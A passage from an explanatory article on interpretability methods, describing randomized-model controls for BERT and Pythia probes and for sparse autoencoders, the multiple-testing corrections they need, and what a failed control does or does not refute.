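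Méloux and colleagues ran this test with 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than the random controls. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already present in the token embeddings, and some survives a pass through random layers.

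The third experiment used a different null model, which kept the trained embeddings and randomized everything else. Probes were trained to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the activations after the random layers explained about 38%. The trained model's last layers explained clearly more, so they had added something to what the embeddings provided. A null model with random embeddings would have tested whether the model as a whole had learned any geography, which is a much easier test to pass.

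The test can still produce false positives if researchers apply it to many layers without correcting for the number of tests. For BERT's 12 layers, a simple correction requires *p* to be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004. With 100 random models, *p* cannot go below 0.0099, so no layer could pass. Researchers would need at least 239 random models.

### What a failed control condemns

When a random model scores as high as a trained one, the score is not evidence that training produced the features, however high it is. The score may still be a sound measure of something else. For example, describing a direction as active for "small" is correct in a random model too, and the description lets people predict when the direction will be active.

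Similar interpretability scores for trained and random models do not establish that the features are at fault. Heap and colleagues found that trained models had more complex features than random ones even where the scores were alike, and they do not claim that autoencoders miss what a model has learned. Yona and Greenfeld had similarly pointed out that two saliency maps can look alike because both are right. The strongest direct evidence against the features comes from the synthetic data, where three autoencoder designs missed more than 90% of the known features. It is uncertain how far this result applies to language models, because TopK's advantage on the same data did not carry over to them.

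The effect of a failed randomized control depends on the claim. The claim "this direction is active for words about size" needs only a check on new text. The claim "the model learned this in its middle layers" loses its support if the direction is equally easy to find with those layers randomized. That result does not refute the claim "the model uses this direction", because a trained model may well use information that was already in its input. To test that claim, researchers have to change the activation along the direction and compare the effect on the output with that of an equally large change along a random direction.
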